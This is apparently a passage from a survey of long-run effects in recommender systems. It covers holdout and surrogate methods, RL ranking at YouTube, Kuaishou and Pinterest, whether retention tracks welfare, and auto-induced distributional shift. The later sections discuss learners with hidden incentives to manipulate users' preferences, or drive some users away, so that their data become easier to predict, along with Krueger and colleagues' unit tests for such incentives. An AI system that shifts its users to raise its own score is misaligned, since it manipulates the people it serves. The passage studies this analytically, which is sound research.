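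The same reversal has appeared in content ranking. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula, including terms that demoted clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users were more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active than other users after two years. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant, users at first worked harder to find what they wanted and then came back less often.

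Early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, and most of them thought such conflicts were rare. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find a single test in which a statistically significant result had reversed. Several platforms have also kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to stay than users whose feeds were ranked by predicted engagement. A system with a short horizon therefore often picks the item that is also better in the long run.

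The record of past tests is biased because platforms usually stop a test quickly when the early results look very bad. They seldom run one long enough to see a recovery that would have come after six months.

Effects change in size over time far more often than in direction. Workshop participants put the "half-life" of a ranking change's effect on daily users at about a month, the time it takes for half of the eventual effect to appear. If the effect builds up along an exponential curve, only about 15% of it is visible after a week, so a test of that length can easily miss a small but lasting gain. YouTube's tests for its Learned Ranking Function ran for about a week.

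### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses what happened.

The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. From April 29 to May 6, it raised the ranking scores of the reminder clips for treated users between 1 and 5 a.m. Each user's boost ended once a clip appeared in her feed, so she got at most one boosted reminder. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control users.

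During the campaign, the treated group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended, and then the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender. In their account, it had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have enjoyed. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little evidence that they liked them, and so it did not show more. On this account, people's responses to the reminder clips revealed a demand that already existed. The system retrained on those responses and kept recommending related material after the boost ended. In the following eight weeks, the share of games in the treated group's recommendations was about 4% higher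 than in the control group's. The shares of anime and sports were also higher, while those of books and cars were lower.

Several results support this explanation. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had been seeing before the experiment. Time spent on live streams, which the video-ranking system does not control, did not change. It should have risen if the celebrities had made people like the whole app more. A reminder that worked only through novelty or persuasion would probably have lost its effect within days.

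The evidence for retraining is still indirect, since Luo and colleagues observed feeds and viewing but not the model. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of games, which would be odd if the system had learned that users liked celebrity content. A change in habits might also have altered the feed. People who start watching at 3 a.m. send the system different data whatever the reason they are awake, and they may like to watch games and anime at that hour. The estimated effect is also startlingly large, with late-night use nearly doubling among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign.

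Whatever the mechanism, a test that ended with the campaign would have missed most of the time the effect lasted. Luo and colleagues did not measure effects on sleep or well-being. The platform said it ran the campaign partly because lost sleep eventually drives users away, but two months may be too short to see that.

### Holdouts

A holdout experiment measures delayed effects directly by keeping some users on the old design for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Some reformers would require platforms to run such experiments, but platforms test few changes this way today. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

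Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users, who serve as a holdout group. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside this group for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024). Those who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. When offered cash to give up Facebook for a month, people with advertisements asked for a median of $31.04 and those without asked for $31.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even nine years after the holdout began, a difference in engagement need not mean a difference in what the service is worth to people. Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Meta during the research.

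A holdout assigns users at random, so researchers can measure an effect without a theory of why users change. But the two groups have to stay separate, which is hard to guarantee when one recommender learns from both. In the sleep-reminder experiment, for example, treated users' responses may have altered what the control group saw. If so, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

Many companies use one holdout to evaluate a team's work over six to twelve months. This measures the combined effect of every change in that period, so they can't tell from the result which change was responsible.

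Running an A/B test for longer may not reveal what users have learned, because the immediate effect of a change drifts with the seasons and with other updates, and this drift can hide a small learned effect. Google therefore gave both groups the same version after the test, so any remaining difference must come from what users had learned. To measure learning during the test, the team also compared, each day, users who had the new version throughout with users who had it only for that day.

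### Predicting late effects from early ones

Most companies don't want to wait a year to approve a change, so they look for a surrogate, an early result that predicts a late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into one prediction. An analyst uses old data to learn how, say, two weeks of behaviour relate to behaviour six months later, then applies that relationship to both groups in a new two-week test. The difference between the two groups' predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

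The method depends on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that once we know a user's early results, knowing which version she had doesn't help us predict her later behaviour. Comparability means that the relationship between early results and later behaviour in the old data still holds in the new test.

The two-item example violates surrogacy if the only early result is first-day minutes. In most logs, people who watch more today are more likely to return tomorrow, so the method would predict that A keeps more users. But A drives people away in a way that first-day minutes don't measure. Adding a second early result, whether the user came back on day 2, would correct the prediction.

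Netflix tested a simple version of the surrogate index on 200 past experiments, using the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the early and late conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But around 79% of the tested versions had no clear effect at 63 days, so a rule that never found any effect would have agreed 79% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely. The surrogate identified 65% of the versions that were clear improvements at 63 days and never recommended one that turned out to be clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that running more short tests would make up for the missed improvements. Two months is still short compared with Facebook's two-year reversal.

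Both assumptions often fail. A permanent change keeps affecting users after the early results are measured, which violates surrogacy. Old data can also mislead, because people with plenty of free time watch more this week and return more next month, even if watching more doesn't cause them to return. On Pandora, estimates from such data sometimes had the wrong sign.

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) use data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 directly from its effects over the first 20 days. They base the prediction on the past experiments with the most similar early results. This approach doesn't require surrogacy, but it assumes that the new experiment belongs to the same family as the old ones. It also needs a large stock of long experiments, which few companies have.

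### Estimating lifetime value from a two-week test

A 2026 method from researchers at Huawei extrapolates from the test itself. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, start from the fact that users enter a test on different days. Someone who joined on day 1 has a week of exposure on day 8, and someone who joined on day 3 has a week of exposure on day 10. The method estimates the effect after each length of exposure from every group that has reached it, and gives more weight to the more precise estimates. It then fits a curve to the results:

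effect after t days = c + a·e^(−bt)

The second term fades with time, which leaves c as the long-term effect on users who are still active.

That number, like minutes per active user, leaves out users who quit, so the method also fits curves to the share of users who remain. For each future day, it multiplies the predicted activity of a remaining user by the predicted share remaining, then adds up the days to get the value of a user over the rest of her time on the service. In the two-item example, the long-term effect of switching from B to A is a gain of 2 minutes a day per active user, but the lifetime effect is a loss of 30 minutes.

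Simionato and colleagues took 14 days of clicks by 41,768 users on advertisements placed between streams, and added artificial effects so that clicks rose at first and then faded while more users quit. The first week showed a gain of 0.32 clicks and the estimated long-term effect was 0.02, but the estimated change in lifetime value was −0.70. Someone who looked only at the first two numbers might have launched a harmful change. Their method's confidence intervals were half as wide as those from Google's daily comparison, but its average error for the long-term effect was only slightly smaller.

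All of this assumes that users who join on different dates are alike, and that both behaviour and departures continue to follow curves of this shape long after the test ends. Google's experience with advertisements provides some support for the shape. The simulation can't test it, because the artificial effects followed the same kind of curve. A change like Facebook's cut in notifications, whose benefits took up to a year to appear, may have too little effect in the first fortnight for any curve to capture.

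Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can check such forecasts only by running some long experiments. Even a surrogate that passes the check can fail once engineers start optimizing for it. In an example from their workshop, engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, so a team raises day-7 engagement by sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement then no longer predicts day-60 engagement.

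## Deployed recommenders that optimize long-run engagement

A year-long holdout can show that a change drove users away, but only after the ranking model has made billions of choices without that information. To account for later effects when it chooses, the model needs a score for each possible recommendation that includes what the user will probably do afterwards. In reinforcement learning, this score is called a Q-value.

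### Q-values

Let s be the user's state, meaning what the system knows about her at that moment, such as her viewing history and the time of day. Let a be a recommendation and s′ the state she is in afterwards. The Q-value of a is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′))

where r is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′ under the system's policy. V(s′) is itself the Q-value of whatever the policy recommends next, so each Q-value depends on later ones. In the two-item example, showing A once and B from then on yielded 74 minutes. That is the Q-value of A, with γ = 1, under a policy that always shows B.

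This recursion lets a system learn long-run values without waiting to observe all of a user's future behavior. Suppose the system estimates a video's value at 60 minutes. A user watches the video for 5 minutes and then reaches a page with an estimated value of 70 minutes. With γ = 1, this visit suggests that the video is worth 5 + 70 = 75 minutes. If the system moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 60 to 75, the new estimate is 61.5 minutes.

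Ie and colleagues used a version of this update called SARSA, which estimates values under the policy that produced the log.

### SlateQ

A video app shows a whole page of items, called a slate, at once. There are about 10³⁰ ways to fill ten places in order from 1,000 candidates, so no system could try every slate even once. Ie and colleagues developed SlateQ, which avoids this problem by calculating the value of a slate from the values of its items.

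This requires two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from each slate, and both the reward and her next state depend only on the item she picks. The value of slate A is then

Q(s, A) = sum over items i of P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the probability that she picks item i from that slate, and Q̄(s, i) is the item's long-run value once she has picked it. Picking nothing counts as one of the items.

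In the example below, the user picks each option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight on the page.

| Option | Choice weight | Minutes now, if picked | Long-run minutes, if picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| News summary | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Guitar lesson | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A page with the prank clip and the guitar lesson is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 long-run minutes. If the news summary replaces the clip, each option has a one-in-three chance and the page is worth (20 + 30 + 5)/3, or about 18.3. A myopic system would choose the first page because it gets 4.6 minutes now, compared with 3 for the second. The clip lowers the long-run total partly by drawing clicks away from the lesson.

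The single-pick assumption fits YouTube well, since people watch one video at a time and the system logs a return to the page as a new choice. It is less safe to assume that videos a user sees but doesn't pick have no effect on her. A page of lurid thumbnails may put her off the app even if she clicks on the one decent video, and SlateQ would attribute that effect to the video she clicked. Ie and colleagues accept that unpicked items can affect users, for instance by making them curious, but treat the assumption as a reasonable simplification.

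In a simulation with 20 items and slates of three, SlateQ raised engagement by 6.3% over random recommendations. A method that learned a separate value for each of the 1,140 possible slates raised it by 2.2% and took about six times as long to train.

### The 2019 test on YouTube

In 2019, Ie and colleagues reported an early full-scale live test of these ideas on YouTube's homepage. The baseline was the homepage's highly tuned production system, which ranked videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that prediction with a SlateQ estimate of long-run engagement. They left the other predictions in the score unchanged and gave the new model the same inputs and network design as the old one.

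They discounted by elapsed time instead of by number of recommendations, so a visit next week counted for less than one in an hour. They also cut off each user's trajectory after N days, but the paper does not give the value of N.

A small share of users got the new system for three weeks. Their sessions had more engagement time than the control group's, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper graphs the gain but gives no overall figure in the text. The test showed that long-run values could work in a system with about a billion users, but three weeks of longer sessions is weak evidence about whether people will keep using the system for years.

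### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

Wu and colleagues described a system in 2024 that takes the usual short-term predictions, such as the chance of a click, and learns to turn them into a ranking with the highest long-run reward. It replaced a hand-designed formula whose weights YouTube had tuned by automatic search.

The system assumes that a user looks down the page from the top. At each video she may click, move on to the next one, or leave the page. Leaving the page isn't the end, because she may come back later through the homepage or a search. What matters is therefore the "lift", the amount by which clicking a video raises future reward above what it would have been if she had left. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single objective, the best order sorts videos by

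chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift

Suppose a user who leaves the page will still bring 20 units of future reward. If shown video X, the user has a 50% chance of clicking and a 50% chance of leaving, and a click raises the total to 26. If shown video Y, the user has an 80% chance of clicking and a 20% chance of leaving, but a click raises the total only to 23. Each video's score is its click probability times the reward a click adds, so X scores 0.5 × 6 = 3 and Y scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and X ranks first. Without subtracting the 20, X would score 13 and Y 18.4, and Y would rank first.

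YouTube ran an experiment in which the recommender assigned zero value to users leaving the watch page. Reward from the page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the main metric for the whole platform fell by 0.46%, so the page's gain came at the expense of the rest of YouTube.

The first version raised the main metric, long-term cumulative user satisfaction, by 0.21% over the old formula. Adding the model of how users move down the page raised it a further 0.66%. The reward is "user satisfaction on watches", and the paper cites an earlier Google paper for the details. This makes the reward harder to judge than one based on clicks, but YouTube does use surveys to measure satisfaction elsewhere.

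### Kuaishou

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a Kuaishou recommender designed to minimize the total time between a user's sessions. The system has run in Kuaishou's main app for a long time, and the company reports that it has consistently raised retention and the number of daily users.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that follows the relationship between each user and each author, or video creator. Every interaction between the two counts as one step, even if the next comes weeks later. A click, a sufficiently long view, a follow and a virtual gift each earn a reward of 1, and the system learns a separate long-run value for each. It then adjusts the author's ordinary ranking score by the factor with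 the highest estimated value. The horizon has no fixed end, but a γ of 0.9 worked best in offline tests, which gives it an effective length of about ten interactions.

The company can base the long-run value on different behaviours, so the same method can serve quite different goals. For its short-video feed, it used watch time. On the live-stream feed of Kwai, another of its apps, it used follows and gifts, and revenue rose by 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%).

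In Kuaishou's search engine, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, set out to optimize satisfaction. Their satisfaction reward for a page of results is zero if the user rewords her query, which suggests that she didn't find what she wanted. Otherwise it is

½ × e^(−g/T) + ½ × (1 if she searches again the next day, 0 if not)

where g is the time until her next search, relative to her own usual gap, and T is a constant. With T = 1, a user who searches again after her usual gap and returns the next day scores 0.68. A user who finds a complete answer and has no need to search again until five times her usual gap has passed scores 0.003, if that takes her beyond the next day. The final reward also counts clicks and long views and penalizes irrelevant results.

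### Pinterest

Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to personal boards, has pursued long-run value by training its ordinary ranking model to predict what happens after a recommendation. It turns the observed outcomes into labels for training, then adds the model's prediction to the weighted sum that sets each Pin's score. This approach does not use policy-gradient RL, which directly adjusts a policy towards choices that were followed by more reward.

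*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) uses a label for whether a user saves a Pin and then returns to it. A return counts if the user taps the saved Pin within six days or sees it again on the day of the save. The researchers chose the six-day window because revisits drop off quickly. People who revisited sooner were also active on more days over the next month, but the researchers warn that this may be because active people come back sooner.

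In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) credit a recommended Pin with what the user does in the rest of the session. Saves, downloads and screenshots earn points, discounted by a factor of γ for each step after the first. If each action is worth one point and γ is 0.9, a save two steps after the recommendation and a download four steps after it earn the Pin 0.9 + 0.729 ≈ 1.63 points.

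To choose these rewards, the team looked for behaviour that came before a lasting rise in activity. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were associated with a higher chance of this rise. Skimming many categories was associated with a lower chance after the team adjusted for how many Pins people had seen, but with a higher chance before that adjustment.

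Pinterest also added a penalty for Pins that users open and abandon almost at once. The first version used a one-second cut-off for everyone and improved the homepage's overall numbers. Those averages hid harm to less active users, who were the most likely to leave. Longer measurement showed them becoming less engaged and returning less. A half-second cut-off for those users fixed the problem.

The table gives the main tests of these newer systems.

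| Source | Test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Kuaishou short videos, 20% of users, November–December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Pinterest related Pins, 24 million users, two months in 2025 | Active users +0.10%, total time +0.39% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pinterest homepage, 1.5% of traffic, 3–4 weeks; reward for downloads and screenshots | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, time in app +0.10% |
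| Zhou and colleagues | Kuaishou search, 10% of traffic, two months | Watch time +0.611%, reworded queries −0.319% |

Gains this small can still matter to a company. Li and colleagues consider even a 0.02% rise in retention highly significant at Kuaishou's size. The companies ran and reported all of these tests themselves.

### What the rewards count

These systems optimize over longer periods than a single click, such as a session, a week or a series of interactions with an author. But apart from YouTube's satisfaction measure, nearly all their rewards are still based on engagement or return visits. The Kuaishou and Pinterest systems would still be rewarded for the nights the guitar learner regretted, as long as she kept saving, following and coming back.

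Two of the rewards can conflict with the user's interests. A virtual gift costs the viewer money but adds to the reward just as a click does. Kuaishou's search reward, as the example showed, gives a low score to an answer so good that the user has no further questions.

The return behaviour a recommender rewards also affects which topics do well. On Pinterest, people often saved Pins on health, parenting and crafts but revisited them less. After the company started rewarding revisits, saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and tended to fall for finance, health and quotes. Revisits may miss some useful Pins, such as a recipe that improves someone's diet without being opened again.

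### Why horizons stay short

A company that wants to keep customers for ten years still trains its recommender on sessions, days or weeks. One reason is that, as Cai notes, it is hard to divide the reward for a return visit among the videos that came before it. Jiang and colleagues point out that a notification, a change to the app or a new interest can also bring people back, so the return may not be due to the recommender at all.

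Random variation adds to the difficulty. Suppose that 90% of users return in a given week, and that Kuaishou's 0.021% gain is a relative one. Among 100,000 users, the new system would bring back about 19 more people. By chance alone, the number who return would vary between groups of that size with a standard deviation of about 95, so detecting the gain reliably takes tens of millions of users. A single recommendation has a far smaller effect than changing the whole policy.

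The recursion behind Q-values reduces this noise by replacing the distant future with an estimate, but the estimate can be wrong. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) write in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* that adding up observed rewards gives very noisy values, while updating one estimate from another can become unstable when the system uses neural networks and learns from old logs.

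Training on old logs also causes problems. Suppose the previous policy always followed guitar lessons with dull videos. The log will then show people leaving soon after a lesson, even if they would have stayed under a better policy. The log may also contain few examples of what the new policy would recommend, and a model can greatly overestimate the value of unfamiliar choices.

Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022) at the Chinese company Tencent dealt with this in *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* by keeping the new policy close to choices in the log and trying random variations on some live users. Their system increased time in the app by 2.55%, but it optimized only over a single session.

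YouTube's Learned Ranking Function avoids old logs by training each version on recent data from its own small slice of traffic, about 1%. This shortens its horizon, because it learns from the rewards that users actually generated over the past few days and cannot count an effect that takes a month to appear. Even a system with long records may learn little from them if each choice has only a slight effect, as in the Chocolate and Kale simulations.

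### Do people return to what is good for them?

The usual defence of these objectives is that people return to what is good for them, so a system that brings more people back must benefit them. Zou and colleagues reward a recommender when users return quickly, arguing that satisfied people use a system more often. Ie and colleagues write that an item's long-run value reflects engagement and "hence reflects some form of user satisfaction".

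This argument assumes people can tell whether an app is good for them. They can judge this better when deciding whether to open it than when the next video starts by itself. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits should be a better guide to welfare than minutes spent. A misleading thumbnail can get someone to click, but a person who keeps feeling misled will eventually stop coming back. However, people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues did not fully foresee their own self-control problems. Harm that builds up slowly, such as lost sleep, is also hard to trace to an app.

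The argument also depends on people leaving apps that serve them badly and staying with apps that serve them well. Good experimental evidence supports part of this. Bing users came back less often when Microsoft made the search results worse, and Facebook users became less active within two years of losing protections against clickbait.

Theory also supports it. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models people who visit more often when they get enough out of the content and gradually leave when they don't, but who lose interest if they consume too much. In such a model, even a platform that optimizes only for engagement has a reason to suggest a break.

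Ma (2024) proves a more general result in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*. In the model, new users arrive in every period, and each existing user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of her recommendations and e is a trait the system can't observe. Under these assumptions, a new algorithm ends up with more users than the old one if and only if its average recommendation quality is higher once the user base has settled.

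Short tests can still favor the worse algorithm. In one of Ma's examples, half of new users get recommendations of quality 0.75 and the other half 0.25, and a new algorithm changes these to about 0.70 and 0.44. Working through the model shows that average quality at first rises from 0.625 to 0.637, and the share of users leaving falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. Yet the platform ends up with 3.5% fewer users. The well-served users made up three-quarters of its audience because they stayed so long, but they now leave sooner.

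But Ma's theorem shows only that two kinds of engagement agree in the long run. The model can't show that retention tracks welfare, because it assumes that the recommender affects departures only through quality, and its real-world examples of quality are engagement measures such as click-through and completion rates.

People can also leave because an app has served them well, and a retention objective counts these departures as losses. The guitar learner may stop watching lessons once she can play, and someone who has found a flat stops looking at listings.

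People may keep using an app for reasons other than satisfaction, such as habit, for which there is strong evidence. If cutting use now also lowers later use, as it did in the phone experiment, then a recommender that increases use of an app now can raise later use without improving the app.

People may also return because they have no good alternative. A parent may dislike a social network but need it because the school posts its notices there. In a randomized test, both groups have the same alternatives, so this can't by itself explain why one group returns more. But it can hide harm, because people who have to come back will do so whether the recommendations improve or get worse. Training a system on retention therefore does little to make it serve them well.

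Finally, a user's return shows at most that a visit seemed better than the alternative, not how much better. A person who opens an app every day for something mildly amusing has the same retention as one who opens it every day for something she loves. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a recommender with an infinite horizon and still scores its policy separately on engagement and on the value users get. The two can diverge however long the horizon is.

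Retention is therefore most useful as a warning. A drop in retention often means something has gone wrong, at least for users who are free to leave, but an increase is much weaker evidence that users are better off.

Better experiments could separate the explanations. A platform could randomly assign a new recommender for several months and then ask people in both groups how much they would have to be paid to give up the app for a month, as researchers did in Facebook's advertising holdout. If the new system satisfies people more, those who have it should ask for more. Habit could also raise their price, so the platform could pay some people in each group to stay away for a few weeks before asking. If the extra visits came from habit, much of the difference between the groups' prices should disappear after the break. Offering everyone a tool for limiting their use, like the one in the phone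 experiment, would provide another check.

To tell whether people return because they lack alternatives, researchers would need to see what happens when leaving becomes easier, for instance when a rival service opens or a new rule lets people take their contacts with them. If many daily users then left, their earlier visits were poor evidence of satisfaction. Even clear evidence of satisfaction would not show whether the system had served people's existing tastes or changed them.

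The published Kuaishou and Pinterest tests report almost nothing of this kind. The closest they come to recording direct complaints is in the results for the second version of Pinterest's penalty, when people hid and reported fewer Pins.

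## Auto-induced distributional shift: when a system changes the users it learns from

A recommender learns from a log of what people do, and what people do depends partly on what the recommender has shown them. If a month of recommended guitar lessons makes a user more interested in the guitar, the next month's log contains more clicks on guitar videos. The model then trains on choices that reflect tastes its earlier recommendations helped form.

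Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is any change that a learning system's own behaviour causes in the data distribution, which is how often each kind of user and each kind of response appears in the data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Because of ADS, a recommender can score well either by getting better at predicting what people will click or by making recommendations that change people so they are easier to predict.

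### Who uses the service and what they click

ADS can change the mix of users on a service, P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a news site that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and lose moderate ones. ADS can also change P(y | x), the chance that a given user x clicks a given item y, which is called concept shift. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false news story even once makes people more likely to believe it, and they presume that it also makes people more interested in such stories.

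Either change can raise a model's score without improving the model. Suppose a news app's model predicts the next click correctly 90% of the time for half of its readers and 50% of the time for the other half, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If enough of the hard-to-predict readers leave that they make up only a tenth of the audience, accuracy rises to 86%. If they all stay but narrow their reading until the model is right about them 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 85%.

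ADS can also be what the designers want. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen, so the system's warnings change its own data. This shift serves the designers' goal of reducing crashes, unlike the news app's loss of half its readers, because that app's designers wanted accurate predictions about the readers they had.

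Data also change for reasons unrelated to the system. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will be used on snowy roads in January, and a video app's log will show more football during a World Cup. Such outside drift is hard to distinguish from ADS in a log because both appear as a change in what people click. A randomized experiment can separate them because the World Cup affects the treatment and control groups alike. In the sleep-reminder experiment, randomization made it possible to attribute eight weeks of altered late-night use to a one-week boost.

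### Performative prediction

A navigation app that sends every driver leaving a concert down the same quiet road will soon make that road slow. This is an example of performative prediction, in which using a predictive model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the field, which began with a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

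Its central object is the distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one data point z. Since θ appears in both the error and the data, changing the model can lower the risk through either of them.

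Suppose θ is one number, the predicted chance that a user clicks a guitar video. The app shows more guitar videos when θ is higher, and people who see more of them come to like them more, so the true click rate settles at 0.2 + 0.5θ. An engineer who starts with a prediction of 0.2 observes a click rate of 0.3. She retrains the model to predict 0.3, observes 0.35, and continues towards 0.4. A model that predicts 0.4 is called "performatively stable" because its prediction matches the click rate, so retraining changes nothing.

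It doesn't have the lowest error, though. With squared error, the performative risk is 0.20 + 0.1θ, which is lowest when the model predicts 0. The app then shows few guitar videos, the click rate falls to 0.2, and rare clicks are easier to predict than fairly common ones. This model is "performatively optimal", even though a prediction of 0.2 would fit the resulting data better. Repeated retraining never reaches it, and finding it requires comparing several models after users have adjusted to each.

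Performative prediction and auto-induced distributional shift overlap but differ in emphasis. Work on performative prediction mostly looks for models that perform well despite the shift they cause, or because of it. Krueger and colleagues ask when a learner will use the shift to score better even though its designers did not intend it to. The basic form of performative prediction also assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use, not on earlier ones. A person's taste in videos depends on years of earlier recommendations, so extensions that account for past models fit recommenders better.

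Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the model's influence with outside drift. In their framework the data at time t follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

where P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect and α_t, from 0 to 1, is its share. They prove that repeated retraining keeps close to the stable model if the data do not respond too strongly to the model and the outside part changes slowly. In the guitar example, each retraining halves the distance to the stable prediction. If half of the data came from a fixed outside source, each retraining would cut the distance by three-quarters. Outside influences can therefore make retraining settle faster, but if they change quickly, the model is always fitting last month's world.

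### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A model may not learn to cause a shift, even if the shift would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the model's score. It is revealed if the model, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the model actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

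The news app's model has an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers, because its accuracy would rise if they left. This incentive stays hidden if the model trains only on whether each prediction matched the next click. Training over a longer horizon could reveal it, but the model might still not pursue it if working out which articles make those readers leave is too hard.

A myopic learner usually does not act on the incentive to make users easier to predict, because each training step reduces the error of a single prediction. A reader's visit next week is a separate training example, so this week's recommendation gets no credit for making her easier to predict.

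*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that designers might remove an incentive to influence people by heavily penalizing influence, or hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on people. Making a ranker myopic only hides the incentive, because another process that can influence users could still get a higher score by doing so.

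A system can also change its users' preferences without any incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that learns people's tastes on the assumption that they are fixed, although in the model they drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the system still learns the tastes correctly, so its predictions look accurate. But the more it favours items that already seem best over trying others, the more it can polarize its users. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that lacking an incentive to change people's preferences does not give a learner an incentive to preserve them.

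It is hard to tell from a learner's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden or merely difficult to pursue. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two problems so simple that any learner with a revealed incentive should pursue that incentive. They call these unit tests, after the checks that programmers run on a single piece of code. In both, a learner passes if it ignores a chance to improve its own future data by performing worse now.

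### A dilemma against one's own last move

One unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The reward at each step is

(1 if it cooperated last time) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

which gives four possible payoffs.

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
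|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last time | −1 | −½ |

Defecting gives ½ more reward than cooperating in both rows. Yet a learner that always defects stays in the bottom right cell and gets −½ per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. Cooperating once lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next by 1, so it is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is above ½. With γ = 0, the designers have asked the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

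Cooperation counts as a failure in this test, although it sounds like the better behaviour. It stands for any action that gives up some reward now to create a more favourable situation later. A recommender does this when it shows a slightly less clickable video that makes the user easier to please next month.

The basic learner has a single parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It trains with REINFORCE, a standard RL method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. With γ = 0, these learners almost always passed by learning to defect.

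Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. After every T training steps, PBT scores the learners, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and the copying is an outer loop. Many learners now cooperated, even though the inner loop still had γ = 0 and PBT scored each learner only on its reward at the last of the T steps. Cooperation was most common with large populations (up to 1,000 learners) and short intervals between rounds of copying.

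### A prediction that makes the next one easier

The other unit test uses supervised learning. At each step, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and is penalized by the squared error of each prediction. Both numbers are random and average zero, so the best prediction at any single step is zero for both.

The number y₂ always has a variance of 1. The number y₁ has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and is always zero in the other. The learner's prediction for y₂ determines which state comes next. If that prediction is above 0.5, y₁ will be zero at the following step and therefore perfectly predictable.

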